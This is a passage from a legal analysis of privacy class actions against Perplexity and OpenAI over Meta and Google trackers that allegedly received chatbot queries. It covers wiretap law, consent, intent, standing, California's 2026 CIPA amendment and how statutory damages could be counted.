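Clicks on suggested questions would probably have counted as contents of a communication. In another case, Jane Doe had allegedly clicked a button marked "For Me" on a clinic's self-assessment form, and the clinic argued that the answer meant nothing to Meta without the question. Judge Chhabria thought Doe was probably right but didn't need to decide the issue. Perplexity's buttons would have given Noel a better argument than Doe had, because each contains a whole question.

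### Whether anyone read the messages "in transit"

Jane Doe lost because of the words "in transit", which judges have read in two ways. Some think an outside company only has to capture a message as someone sends it, or almost as they send it. Others think the company must also read the message in the fraction of a second before it arrives. In April 2025, Judge Charles Breyer took the stricter view in Torres v. Prudential Financial, where a company had captured messages and stored them on a server without reading them on the way.

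Judge Chhabria agreed with him. Both sides in Doe's case accepted that the Pixel's report left for Meta about 0.2 seconds after her own request went to the clinic's website. The report was encrypted and travelled in pieces, so Meta had to receive and reassemble them before it could use the data, and by then her request had reached the clinic's website.

Doe argued that Meta read the data when its filters removed information it did not want to store. The judge compared the filtering to sorting mail. He wrote that reading requires "some effort at understanding the substantive meaning" of a message, which automatic filtering does not involve.

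Her better argument came from a question the judge had raised. The reading clause also covers attempts "to learn" what a message says, so a company that captures a message to study it later might already be making an attempt while the message is in transit. The judge found this plausible but rejected it for two reasons. Section 632, the next section of the act, already prohibits recording confidential conversations, and it would add little for internet messages if section 631 covered the same conduct. CIPA is also a criminal statute, and California courts resolve ambiguities in criminal statutes in the defendant's favour (the rule of lenity).

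He called it strange that the law should treat Meta differently depending on whether it receives a message just before or just after the website does, since Meta does the same thing in both cases. He reached his conclusion "albeit without a great deal of confidence".

Noel's facts were in some ways weaker than Doe's. Perplexity's software can write a title only after it receives the question, so a report containing the title must come later. The same is true of the address if Perplexity's server creates it. Noel reportedly claimed that some chat data reached Meta and Google before Perplexity. A recording that proved this would have overcome the problem of the 0.2 seconds, but he would still have had to show that Meta read the data in transit rather than merely collecting it.

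Noel would have had a better chance before other judges. In January 2026 Judge Susan Illston, of the same court, refused to dismiss most of Krzyzek v. OpenX, a suit against a registered data broker. She let the plaintiffs continue with claims under section 631(a) and ECPA, among others, according to the National Law Review. Noel's lawyers cited her ruling in their complaint. In May 2026, ten days after Noel withdrew, another judge of that court allowed a section 631 claim against Meta over an alleged technique for linking people's browsing on Android phones to their Meta accounts. The Ninth Circuit has also ruled both ways on such claims. In June 2025 it upheld the dismissal of a section 631 claim against Papa John's and two days later revived one against Bloomingdale's, according to Mayer Brown's *The Ninth Circuit Briefly Speaks on CIPA Section 631*.

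Most rulings in favour of plaintiffs came at an early stage, when a judge assumes that the allegations are true and decides only whether the alleged conduct would break the law. Jane Doe's claim also survived that stage but failed two years after she sued, once there was evidence about timing. Inside Class Actions' *California Court Grants Summary Judgment for Defendant* (2025) reports that other federal judges in California have ended CIPA claims on the same point.

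Surviving the early stage would still have helped Noel a lot, because he could then have demanded the companies' records. But Meta could have cited Judge Chhabria's own interpretation to him in its first motion. Perkins Coie's *Court Grants Summary Judgment for CIPA Defendant* predicts that the ruling will help other defendants, though the firm was unsure whether other judges would follow it.

### Section 632 and the verdict against Meta over Flo

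A claim under section 632 would have avoided this problem. That section prohibits intentionally using a recording device to eavesdrop on or record a "confidential communication" without everyone's consent, and it does not mention transit. Judge Chhabria wrote in Doe's case that capturing and recording messages "would seem to be covered by Section 632". PPC Land reports that Noel sued under CIPA generally and mentions only section 631 by number, so he may not have used section 632, though a new complaint could.

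The difficulty with the section 632 claim is showing that the chats were confidential. Courts usually presume that messages sent over the internet are not, because they are written down and easy to pass on. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes an exception for companies that have promised privacy. In Brown v. Google, the court did not apply the presumption to people who had used private browsing mode, because Google had told them that the mode would protect their searches. Perplexity's Incognito message would therefore have been useful evidence. People who chatted without turning on Incognito would have needed another reason to expect confidentiality.

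Plaintiffs have already won a trial against Meta under this section. Women use the app Flo to record information about their reproductive health. Users alleged that Flo had promised to keep this information private but passed it to Meta through Meta's software in the app. In August 2025, a federal jury found that the users had reasonably expected privacy and that Meta had intentionally eavesdropped on or recorded their confidential communications without their consent.

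The Flo case resembles Noel's in that an outside company received sensitive information after the service had made a privacy promise. It shows that a jury can find Meta acted intentionally even when another company chose to install Meta's software. But Flo had promised not to disclose the information, whereas Perplexity's Incognito message was about history and expiry. A jury's verdict also decides only the case in front of it, so Noel could have cited this one as an example, but no judge would have had to follow it.

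### Whether Meta and Google were outsiders

A California appeals court held in 1975 that a person who takes part in a conversation does not break section 631 by tape-recording it. Companies that supply trackers and chat software argue that they are like the maker of the tape recorder, because the website is using their product to record its own conversations.

Courts have developed two tests for whether a supplier is part of the website or an outsider. Under the extension test, a supplier is part of the website if it only collects and stores data on the website's behalf. Under the capability test, it is an outsider if it can use the data for its own purposes, even if it never does.

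*Ambriz v. Google* is the best-known recent example of the capability test. Misael Ambriz called the customer service line of the phone company Verizon, which used Google's AI software for call centres. He alleged that Google had listened to and recorded the call. The US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed his first complaint but let him revise it (*Ambriz v. Google, LLC*). The court allowed the revised case to proceed on 10 February 2025, according to Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025).

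Google's terms said it could use customers' data to improve its AI models if the customer agreed. Google replied that its contract prohibited such use without permission, but the judge decided that this made no difference because Google was still able to use the data that way, as the National Law Review explains. Judge Illston used the same test six months later in a case about an AI system that takes pizza orders by phone for Domino's and other restaurants, according to Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025).

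The capability test would not have excused Noel from proving that his chats reached Meta and Google. Ambriz alleged that Google had already captured his call, and the dispute was about what Google was able to do with it afterwards. PPC Land misdescribed the test in its coverage of Noel's withdrawal, writing that it makes a company liable when its technical infrastructure allows a transfer of data, even if nobody has shown that a transfer took place.

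Noel hardly needed the capability test against Meta. Judge Chhabria found in Doe's case that Meta can use the Pixel's reports to choose who sees ads and to train the systems that decide what its users see, so few would liken Meta to a tape recorder. Google had a better argument for Analytics, which mainly produces reports for the website's owner, than for its advertising tags.

### Consent under state and federal law

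CIPA requires the consent of everyone in the conversation. Perplexity plainly agreed to its own trackers, so the dispute would have been about whether its users did. Batt thinks the act requires affirmative, informed agreement, and that even clicking "I agree" on a general privacy policy might not be enough. In a case about trackers on a video game website, the court asked "whether the user agreed to the specific use or collection". By that standard, a user who knows that Perplexity will read a question has not thereby agreed to let Meta receive it.

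Perplexity would have pointed to its privacy policy as evidence of consent, at least for people who had registered. Google could have argued that people with Google accounts had also agreed to the transfer by accepting its terms and privacy policy. In an earlier case, Google's lawyer more or less conceded that these cover data it receives from other companies' websites. But Google says in the same policy that it does not show personalised ads based on health, so a user could fairly have expected Google not to want questions about liver cancer.

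Judges seem reluctant to dismiss claims about health information on grounds of consent. In June 2026 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss such claims on those grounds in a suit against an online pharmacy that had used Facebook's pixel, according to Mealey's *Judge Partly Denies Online Pharmacy’s Motion To Dismiss Wiretap, CIPA Claims* (2026).

Consent works differently under ECPA. The federal act prohibits intentionally using a device to intercept the contents of an electronic message, unless one party to the conversation has agreed. Perplexity was a party, and by installing the trackers it had agreed to them. This defence is so obvious in tracker cases that Judge Chhabria once wrote that it "would leap off the page".

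Consent is no defence if someone intercepts a message "for the purpose of committing any criminal or tortious act". A tortious act is a wrong that people can sue over, such as an invasion of privacy. Noel's best argument was that Meta and Google wanted the conversations so they could build profiles of people's health and finances without their knowledge, and that this profiling was itself an invasion of privacy.

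The companies would have answered that their purpose was to make money. They could have relied on a Ninth Circuit ruling that the wrongful purpose must be separate from the recording itself. Judge Chhabria accepted this answer from Google in a 2024 footnote. Other judges have been more receptive to plaintiffs. LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, reports that five of the seven rulings that considered this limit in January 2026 let the ECPA claim continue.

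Plaintiffs have done best in cases about trackers in hospitals' patient portals, where sharing the data may also break health privacy law. Few laws specifically protect what people tell a search engine, so Noel would have had to rely on more general wrongs, and his ECPA claim was probably weaker than his CIPA claim on this point. He still had good reason to include it, because ECPA applies throughout the country. CIPA's Section 631 covers messages sent from or received in California, so a Utah resident might have had to prove where Perplexity's servers were.

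### What Meta and Google intended

Google and Meta would probably have denied intending to collect sensitive data. Google had already responded to the lawsuit by saying that businesses manage the data they collect and must inform users. Meta had cited its ban on sending it sensitive data.

Noel's complaint, as quoted by PPC Land, alleged that Meta and Google let the data keep coming because it is "vital to their business models". On this view, the bans exist mainly so the companies can deny responsibility.

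Judge Chhabria considered almost the same argument in July 2024 in *John Doe I v. Google LLC*, a case in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Twelve patients had sued Google over its trackers on their healthcare providers' websites. Google had told providers not to use Analytics on pages covered by health privacy law, and had told all developers not to send it information that identifies people. The patients said these warnings gave Google no more than "a modicum of deniability".

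The judge dismissed all twelve claims but gave the patients one more chance to revise them. He wrote that intercepting a message intentionally means doing it "purposefully and deliberately", and that knowing some clients will probably make mistakes is not enough. If a company tells its clients not to send certain data, a plaintiff cannot prove intent simply by asserting that the company hoped they would disobey.

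Judge William Orrick had taken a different view of Meta a year earlier. He thought the court needed evidence to decide what Meta really intended, what it had done to keep health data out and how well its filters worked, because these were questions of fact. Judge Chhabria acknowledged that his own ruling might conflict with this one. In *Smith v. Google, LLC* (2024), a third judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss claims that Google had collected financial data through trackers on tax preparation websites. That case is closer to Noel's questions about tax and retirement savings.

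Judge Orrick's approach seems better at the start of a case. A written ban is some evidence of what a company wants, but it is weak evidence if the company never enforces it, and usually only the company knows whether it does. In Noel's case, internal records could have shown whether anyone at Meta or Google had noticed the chats coming from Perplexity, whether the filters removed them, and whether the advertising systems used what was left.

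Noel's complaint had some of the faults that Judge Chhabria had criticised in the patients' complaint, which was 188 pages long, used an imaginary diabetes patient to explain how ads might work, and did not identify any health-related ad that a plaintiff had seen. Noel's was about 50 pages shorter, but it also used an imaginary user, this time with a question about liver cancer, and none of the coverage mentions an ad. Plaintiffs in the case about hospital websites had stronger evidence from an expert, who looked up ulcerative colitis on a hospital's site and reported seeing an ad about the disease on Facebook within two hours.

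Noel had much better evidence than the patients of what the companies had received. The patients had found Google's code on 91 percent of about 5,300 healthcare websites and apps, but they could not say which pages it was on or what it had sent. Noel's lawyers had recorded the traffic of a single website, although this could not show what the companies had intended.

Google suggests in its statement that Perplexity is to blame. But under section 631, Perplexity can be liable for aiding only if Google or Meta broke the reading clause, which requires wilful conduct. If a court had accepted that neither company wanted the data, the section 631 claim would have failed against Perplexity as well, and Noel would have had to rely on his other claims against it, such as deceit.

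### Standing and the other claims

To sue in federal court, a plaintiff must have suffered a real injury, a requirement called standing. Judge Chhabria thinks that standing in tracking cases depends on how personal the information is. In Jane Doe's case, he wrote that someone might not have standing to sue over a disclosure that they were shopping for a football jersey, but that Doe did because the data suggested she was seeking help for an eating disorder.

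Noel's questions about Social Security and retirement savings fall in between, probably closer to Doe's. The plaintiffs in Krzyzek also had standing, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenX Technologies Consumer Privacy Suit Survives Dismissal Bid* (2026). His proposed class was a bigger problem, because it included everyone whose chats had reached Meta or Google, even people who had only asked for a recipe.

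The claim under the state constitution would have required Noel to show that he reasonably expected privacy and that the intrusion was "highly offensive". Courts call this a high bar and consider the setting and the intruder's motives. An Incognito user's medical question would have made a strong example, but an ordinary question about share buybacks would not.

The Unfair Competition Law requires plaintiffs to have lost money or property. Plaintiffs often argue that their data has a market value and that a company took it without paying. Judge Chhabria rejected this argument in the patients' case, reasoning that people can still sell their data after a company has used it. He had also dismissed Jane Doe's claim under this law because she lacked an economic loss. Noel had no paid plan, so it is hard to see what money he had lost. The Pro and Max subscribers he left out of his class could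 at least have argued that they paid for a service less private than Perplexity had led them to believe.

CDAFA similarly requires "damage or loss". The patients said that cookies had taken up storage space and slowed their computers, but they gave no facts to support this. The act also covers what someone reasonably spends to check whether an intruder has altered, damaged or deleted their data. Noel's complaint was about copying, so this provision would not have helped him much.

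Unjust enrichment usually fails if the other claims do. Jane Doe lost her unjust enrichment claim on the same day as her CIPA claim, in a separate order. Unjust enrichment was also the only claim Judge Illston dismissed in Krzyzek, and she let the plaintiffs revise it. Negligence fits poorly with the rest of Noel's complaint, because negligence means carelessness and he described a deliberate arrangement. But plaintiffs may argue both in case one fails. For the deceit claim, federal rules would have required him to specify which statements misled him and how.

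### California's change to CIPA in 2026

California amended CIPA five months after Noel withdrew, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 690 on 30 September 2026. The original bill would have exempted anything done for a "commercial business purpose" from the act's main prohibitions, an exemption that could have covered much of what Noel complained about. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered this too blunt, and the bill's author, Senator Caballero, agreed to narrow it.

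The final version of the bill concerns only pen registers. A pen register was originally a device that recorded the numbers a phone dialled but not what anyone said. California restricted their use in 2015, and lawyers later argued that a tracker that collects visitors' IP addresses is a pen register too. Most federal judges in the state accepted this argument at an early stage of the case. The bill's sponsor, a business group, said that the number of lawsuits against California businesses had grown from about 600 to 4,000 in 18 months. The defendants included a bakery and a food bank.

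Private individuals can no longer bring such claims over websites and apps, although the state's attorney general still can. The change also applies to pending lawsuits. According to *Newsom Signs SB 690 as Privacy Plaintiffs Shift to New Theories* (Pan, Kiefer and Landis, 2026), it defeats pen register claims filed since 1 January 2025. That would have included any filed by Noel.

If he sued again, he could no longer use the pen register provision for his IP address or the identifiers in his cookies. His claims about the contents of his chats would be unaffected, but WilmerHale's *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law* (2026) notes that they are harder to prove than the collection of an IP address. Nixon Peabody's *California Legislature advances SB 690* (2026) expects defendants to keep relying on consent, the exception for parties to a communication, and arguments about contents and timing.

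Judge Chhabria had asked the Legislature to clarify "in transit", but it did not. When Newsom signed the bill, he wrote that other old parts of CIPA were also "susceptible to abuse", which Pan and colleagues read as a reference to section 631. If the Legislature narrows that section, a later version of Noel's case could lose its most valuable claim.

### What $5,000 per violation could add up to

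CIPA allows a successful plaintiff to recover $5,000 per violation or three times the actual loss, whichever is greater. The total depends mostly on what a court counts as one violation.

A hypothetical user has ten chats with Perplexity and later reopens each one twice. If the site sends one report to Meta and one to Google each time a chat appears on the screen, each company receives 30 reports, for a total of 60.

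| What counts as one violation | Violations | Damages for this user | Damages for 100,000 such users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each user | 1 | $5,000 | $500 million |
| Each company that received the user's data | 2 | $10,000 | $1 billion |
| Each chat | 10 | $50,000 | $5 billion |
| Each chat, counted separately for each company | 20 | $100,000 | $10 billion |
| Each report | 60 | $300,000 | $30 billion |

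Noel could have argued for a high count of violations because section 631 protects "any message, report, or communication". If each message is protected separately, each one that a company intercepts could be a separate violation. The sponsors of SB 690 likewise warned businesses that they could owe at least $5,000 for every visit to a website, and said that plaintiffs had demanded between $20,000 and $5 billion to settle.

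Perplexity, Meta and Google would have argued for one violation per person. They could have quoted the California Supreme Court, which has said that it disfavours "ever-mounting penalties" and narrowly reads the statutes that allow them. Judge Chhabria relied on that passage in Jane Doe's case, so he would probably have preferred a low count. A rule that adds $10,000 in damages each time someone rereads an old chat is also hard to defend.

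Even the lowest count, one violation for each of the 20 million monthly American users that Bateman cites, would come to $100 billion, five times Perplexity's 2025 valuation. Noel's class would have been a different size because it left out paying subscribers but covered more than three years. The highest settlement that Perplexity's chatbot suggested would pay for only 30,000 violations at the full rate.

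## The similar suits against OpenAI

On 5 May 2026, four days after Noel withdrew his case, a Californian named Saje Lim filed a similar proposed class action against OpenAI in the Northern District of California, where Noel had also sued. Lim alleged that OpenAI had put the Meta Pixel and Google Analytics on ChatGPT's website, and that these trackers had sent users' queries and identifying details to Meta and Google. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Sued Over Sharing of Chatbot Queries With Meta, Google* (2026) called the case one of the first federal suits over the illegal disclosure of what people tell AI chatbots.

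Lim v. OpenAI, No. 3:26-cv-04063, lasted eight days. *ChatGPT, Adtech, and the Legal Meaning of a Private Query*, a post by the blogger p4sc4l, reports that Lim withdrew the suit without prejudice on 13 May. ChatGPT wrote the post, which makes it a weak source, but a new suit filed against OpenAI on the same day supports its account. Lim's three lawyers, from Bursor & Fisher, filed it for a different plaintiff, Amargo Couture, this time in the Southern District of California. Couture's complaint repeats, almost word for word, passages that Top Class Actions (2026) quotes from Lim's.

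The reason for the switch is not publicly known. Couture lives in San Diego, where the second court sits, so it was a natural place for her to sue. The move also took the claims out of Judge Chhabria's district, though Lim's lawyers may have found a problem with Lim as a plaintiff. Lim's withdrawal does not count against Couture under the rule on repeated dismissals, because Couture had not sued before.

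### What Couture alleges

In Bursor & Fisher's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), Couture says she used ChatGPT throughout 2025 and 2026 and asked about her health, finances and other private matters. She used the same browser for her Facebook and Google accounts. She alleges that whenever a user entered a question, OpenAI disclosed the question's topic to both companies "in real time".

Her lawyers illustrated this with a harmless question, "Who won the Superbowl in 2005?" ChatGPT titled the chat "Super Bowl 2005 Winner", and the title appeared on the browser tab. The lawyers recorded the browser's traffic on 28 April 2026 and reproduced parts of it in the complaint. According to PPC Land (2026), the Pixel sent Meta the title in a field named pmd[title], along with the c_user and fr cookies, which can identify a Facebook user.

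Google received the same title in the dt field. PPC Land reports that the request also contained a session ID and a hashed copy of the user's email address. If so, Google did not need a shared cookie value to connect the topic to the hashed email. The lawyers also recorded a Google cookie that contains the user's profile ID.

PPC Land identifies one of the recorded requests as a report to Google Ads, although Couture blames only Google Analytics. The Google Ads request could help her, because Google's claim to be a neutral supplier is weaker for its advertising tags.

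The complaint also contains mistakes. The lawyers write that Google can "decrypt" hashed emails, which is wrong. They call ChatGPT's users "patients" in one place and cite a medical confidentiality law in the middle of a sentence about CIPA. They seem to have reused text from a lawsuit against a hospital or clinic. OpenAI can easily attack these mistakes, though they don't affect the recordings.

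### Couture's complaint compared with Noel's

PPC Land calls the two cases "structurally identical". The trackers and basic legal theory are much the same, but Couture sues fewer companies and claims less about what Meta and Google received.

| | Noel v. Perplexity | Couture v. OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | Perplexity, Meta and Google | OpenAI alone |
| Alleged recipients | Meta and Google | Meta and Google |
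| Chat content allegedly sent | Opening prompts, clicked suggestions, links to chats and "complete transcripts" | Chat topics, as shown in titles |
| Identifiers allegedly sent | Emails, Facebook IDs, IP addresses and device details | Facebook IDs to Meta; hashed emails and Google profile IDs to Google |
| Private mode | Prompts allegedly sent even in Incognito mode | No allegation |
| Main proposed class | US users from 7 December 2022 to 4 February 2026, except Pro and Max subscribers | Everyone whose chats and identifying details went to third parties through the website, with no dates |
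| Claims | 14 | Four |
| Length of complaint | 135 to 140 pages | 36 pages |
| Evidence of what was sent | Recordings from browser developer tools | Recordings of a test chat, reproduced in the complaint |

Couture's four counts allege violations of ECPA, CIPA section 631, CIPA section 632, and privacy rights under California's constitution and common law. She seeks $5,000 per violation under CIPA and either $10,000 or $100 a day for each violation under ECPA. PPC Land's coverage of Couture also lists both CIPA sections for Noel's case, so he may have sued under section 632 after all.

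She left out a claim of deceit, so she does not have to prove that she relied on a false statement by OpenAI. Her original complaint quotes no promise from OpenAI like Perplexity's message about Incognito mode.

Couture sued only OpenAI, which spares her from facing Meta's and Google's lawyers, but her section 631 claim still depends on proving that at least one of those companies unlawfully read the messages. Neither company is a party, so her lawyers would have to subpoena their records. Her section 632 count has a similar weakness, because she alleges that Meta and Google recorded her conversations but does not explain in that count why OpenAI should be liable for that.

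Couture's main class is very broad. The complaint's introduction refers to residents of the United States, but the formal definition covers "all persons" and any third party that received their data. Unlike Noel, she includes paying subscribers. Her lawyers can narrow the definition before they ask the judge in the case, Marilyn Huff, to certify the class. Couture also proposes a smaller class of Californians who used the site while in the state. Unlike Noel, she belongs to the California class she proposes.

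### Which case is easier to prove

Couture's factual claims are easier to prove, because trackers routinely collect page titles and her lawyers have a recording of a title leaving the browser. Noel would have needed far more evidence to show that Meta and Google had received complete transcripts. But he alleged a greater intrusion, since the link to a guest's chat could open the whole conversation and some of the sharing took place in a mode that Perplexity called anonymous. LeakyLM found that outsiders could not open ChatGPT's links.

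A title can still reveal a lot. PPC Land quotes Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, a managing director at IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, who compared ChatGPT's topics to the page titles that trackers collect from ordinary websites. He said ChatGPT generates titles during the conversation, probably with a second request to a language model, and OpenAI might instruct that model to leave out health details and other sensitive information. PPC Land concluded that only discovery could show how ChatGPT handles sensitive topics. That seems too pessimistic, because users can read the titles of their own chats.

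Couture's lawyers recorded a question about football, though they could just as easily have recorded one about cancer or bankruptcy. They also didn't include any of Couture's own questions or titles, and she does not identify an ad that followed from one. Noel, by contrast, described his questions about Social Security and retirement savings. The omissions in Couture's complaint could hurt her when she has to show a real injury. In another Pixel case, a federal judge in California dismissed a suit over data from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles because the plaintiffs had not shown that Meta received anything personal or embarrassing, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Calif. Drivers' DMV Data Collection Suit*.

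Couture has the same timing problem as Noel, because a recorded title shows that OpenAI already had the question. But Judge Huff does not have to follow Judge Chhabria's interpretation of "in transit", and the section 632 claim does not depend on whether the question was in transit.

The university research supports Couture more than it supported Noel. Bekos and colleagues found trackers collecting conversation titles on ChatGPT, but not on Perplexity. They found that 11 of the 13 general chatbots that passed titles or prompts to trackers also exposed users' email addresses, so the combination Couture describes is common.

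OpenAI had removed the trackers that collected ChatGPT's titles by the time the Stony Brook team submitted its paper. The team's tests began on 6 May, so the removal presumably came after Lim sued. The lawsuits may have prompted it, but so may LeakyLM, which published its results on 4 May. The removal weakens Couture's request for an order to stop the sharing but does not affect her claims for damages over earlier chats. It also makes her lawyers' recordings more important as evidence, since nobody can now repeat their test on the live site.

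### OpenAI's response

OpenAI did not respond when a reporter asked about the suit in May, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Sued For Allegedly Disclosing Queries To Meta, Google*. By mid-July it had asked the court to dismiss the case. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a federal judge to toss a ChatGPT user's privacy suit* (2026) reports that the company mainly argued that Couture had consented by accepting its privacy policy when she created an account and entered prompts. OpenAI said the policy tells users that their prompts go to vendors and service providers.

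Couture rewrote her complaint before Judge Huff ruled. The new version quotes OpenAI's marketing, according to *OpenAI asks a judge to toss an amended ChatGPT privacy suit* (Drecksler, 2026). A January report from the company called ChatGPT a "healthcare ally" that 40 million people consult each day, and a June report said 200 million people a month ask it about money. Couture alleges that OpenAI encourages people to tell ChatGPT things they would otherwise save for a doctor or a close friend.

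This gives a reason why users might expect confidentiality, which her first complaint lacked. It also makes it harder for OpenAI to suggest that it didn't expect sensitive questions. But OpenAI can invite users to discuss their health without promising to keep the subject from Meta. The June report also came out after Couture sued, so it can't have influenced what she told ChatGPT before then.

OpenAI moved to dismiss the amended complaint on 19 August. It argued that Couture was trying to make ordinary analytics and marketing tools look like eavesdropping devices, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves to dismiss amended US claims over alleged wiretapping* (2026). It also argued that she had agreed to the practices through the terms and privacy policies of ChatGPT, Facebook and Google, since she admits to using all three. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) quotes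 the company as saying that users' information, "including their prompts, may be disclosed to third parties". Drecksler reports that OpenAI says its policies make no exception for questions about health or budgeting.

Permission to send prompts to "vendors and service providers" would clearly cover a company that hosts OpenAI's data, but it less clearly covers Meta if Meta uses the data for its own advertising business. PPC Land reports that OpenAI's policy first disclosed sharing user information with marketing partners for targeting on other companies' services in the version dated 30 April 2026. Couture's lawyers made their recordings two days earlier, and her own chats go back to 2025, so OpenAI would have to show that an older policy already covered the sharing, unless Meta's and Google's terms are enough.

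Judge Huff tentatively set a hearing for 2 November. Press coverage up to early December 2026 reports no ruling, transfer or consolidation with another case, and the latest filing it covers is OpenAI's motion of 19 August. A judge can decide such a motion without a hearing, and the passing of the November date does not mean that the judge has ruled.

A ruling from Judge Huff would not bind the judges in San Francisco if Noel sued again, but they could find it persuasive. A finding that a chat's title counts as the contents of a message would help him. A win for OpenAI on consent would help Perplexity less, at least against guests, because Noel alleged that guests could use the site without seeing or agreeing to a privacy policy.

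### Suits against other chatbot companies

In *AI chatbots*, a commentary published on 29 May, Dinzeo (2026) treated the two OpenAI suits as the start of a new wave of CIPA cases against AI companies. She also noted that OpenAI was building an advertising business. The company had opened its tool for buying ChatGPT ads to all American businesses on 5 May, the day Lim sued. PPC Land reports that OpenAI's principles prohibit selling conversations to advertisers. Couture does not allege that OpenAI sold conversations to the companies that buy ads on ChatGPT, so her case concerns a separate flow of data, as Noel's did.

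In press coverage up to early December, Perplexity and OpenAI are still the only chatbot companies clearly reported to be facing suits over Meta's and Google's trackers, although researchers found trackers on many other chatbots. Several related cases over AI and privacy bear on the same legal questions.

A Grok user has brought a proposed privacy class action against xAI, which tried to move the case to Texas under its terms of service. A federal judge in California refused because neither Grok's sign-up screen nor its chat screen gave reasonably conspicuous notice of those terms, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. The ruling concerned where the case should be heard, not whether users had agreed to share their data, but Couture could cite it against OpenAI's consent defence.

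A judge dismissed a suit accusing Google of using its AI assistant, Gemini, to track private emails, chats and video calls. Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now* reports that the judge found too little detail about what data Google had accessed or what future harm the plaintiffs faced, but let them revise the suit. Couture's recordings give her an advantage in showing what data was accessed, but only for a chat about the Super Bowl.

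Two other ChatGPT users have sued OpenAI, alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. If they are right, the intrusion is greater in one respect than anything Noel or Couture describes, because outsiders read the actual conversations. But a company can argue more convincingly that reviewers it hires to check its chatbot's answers are service providers than that Meta's advertising business is one.
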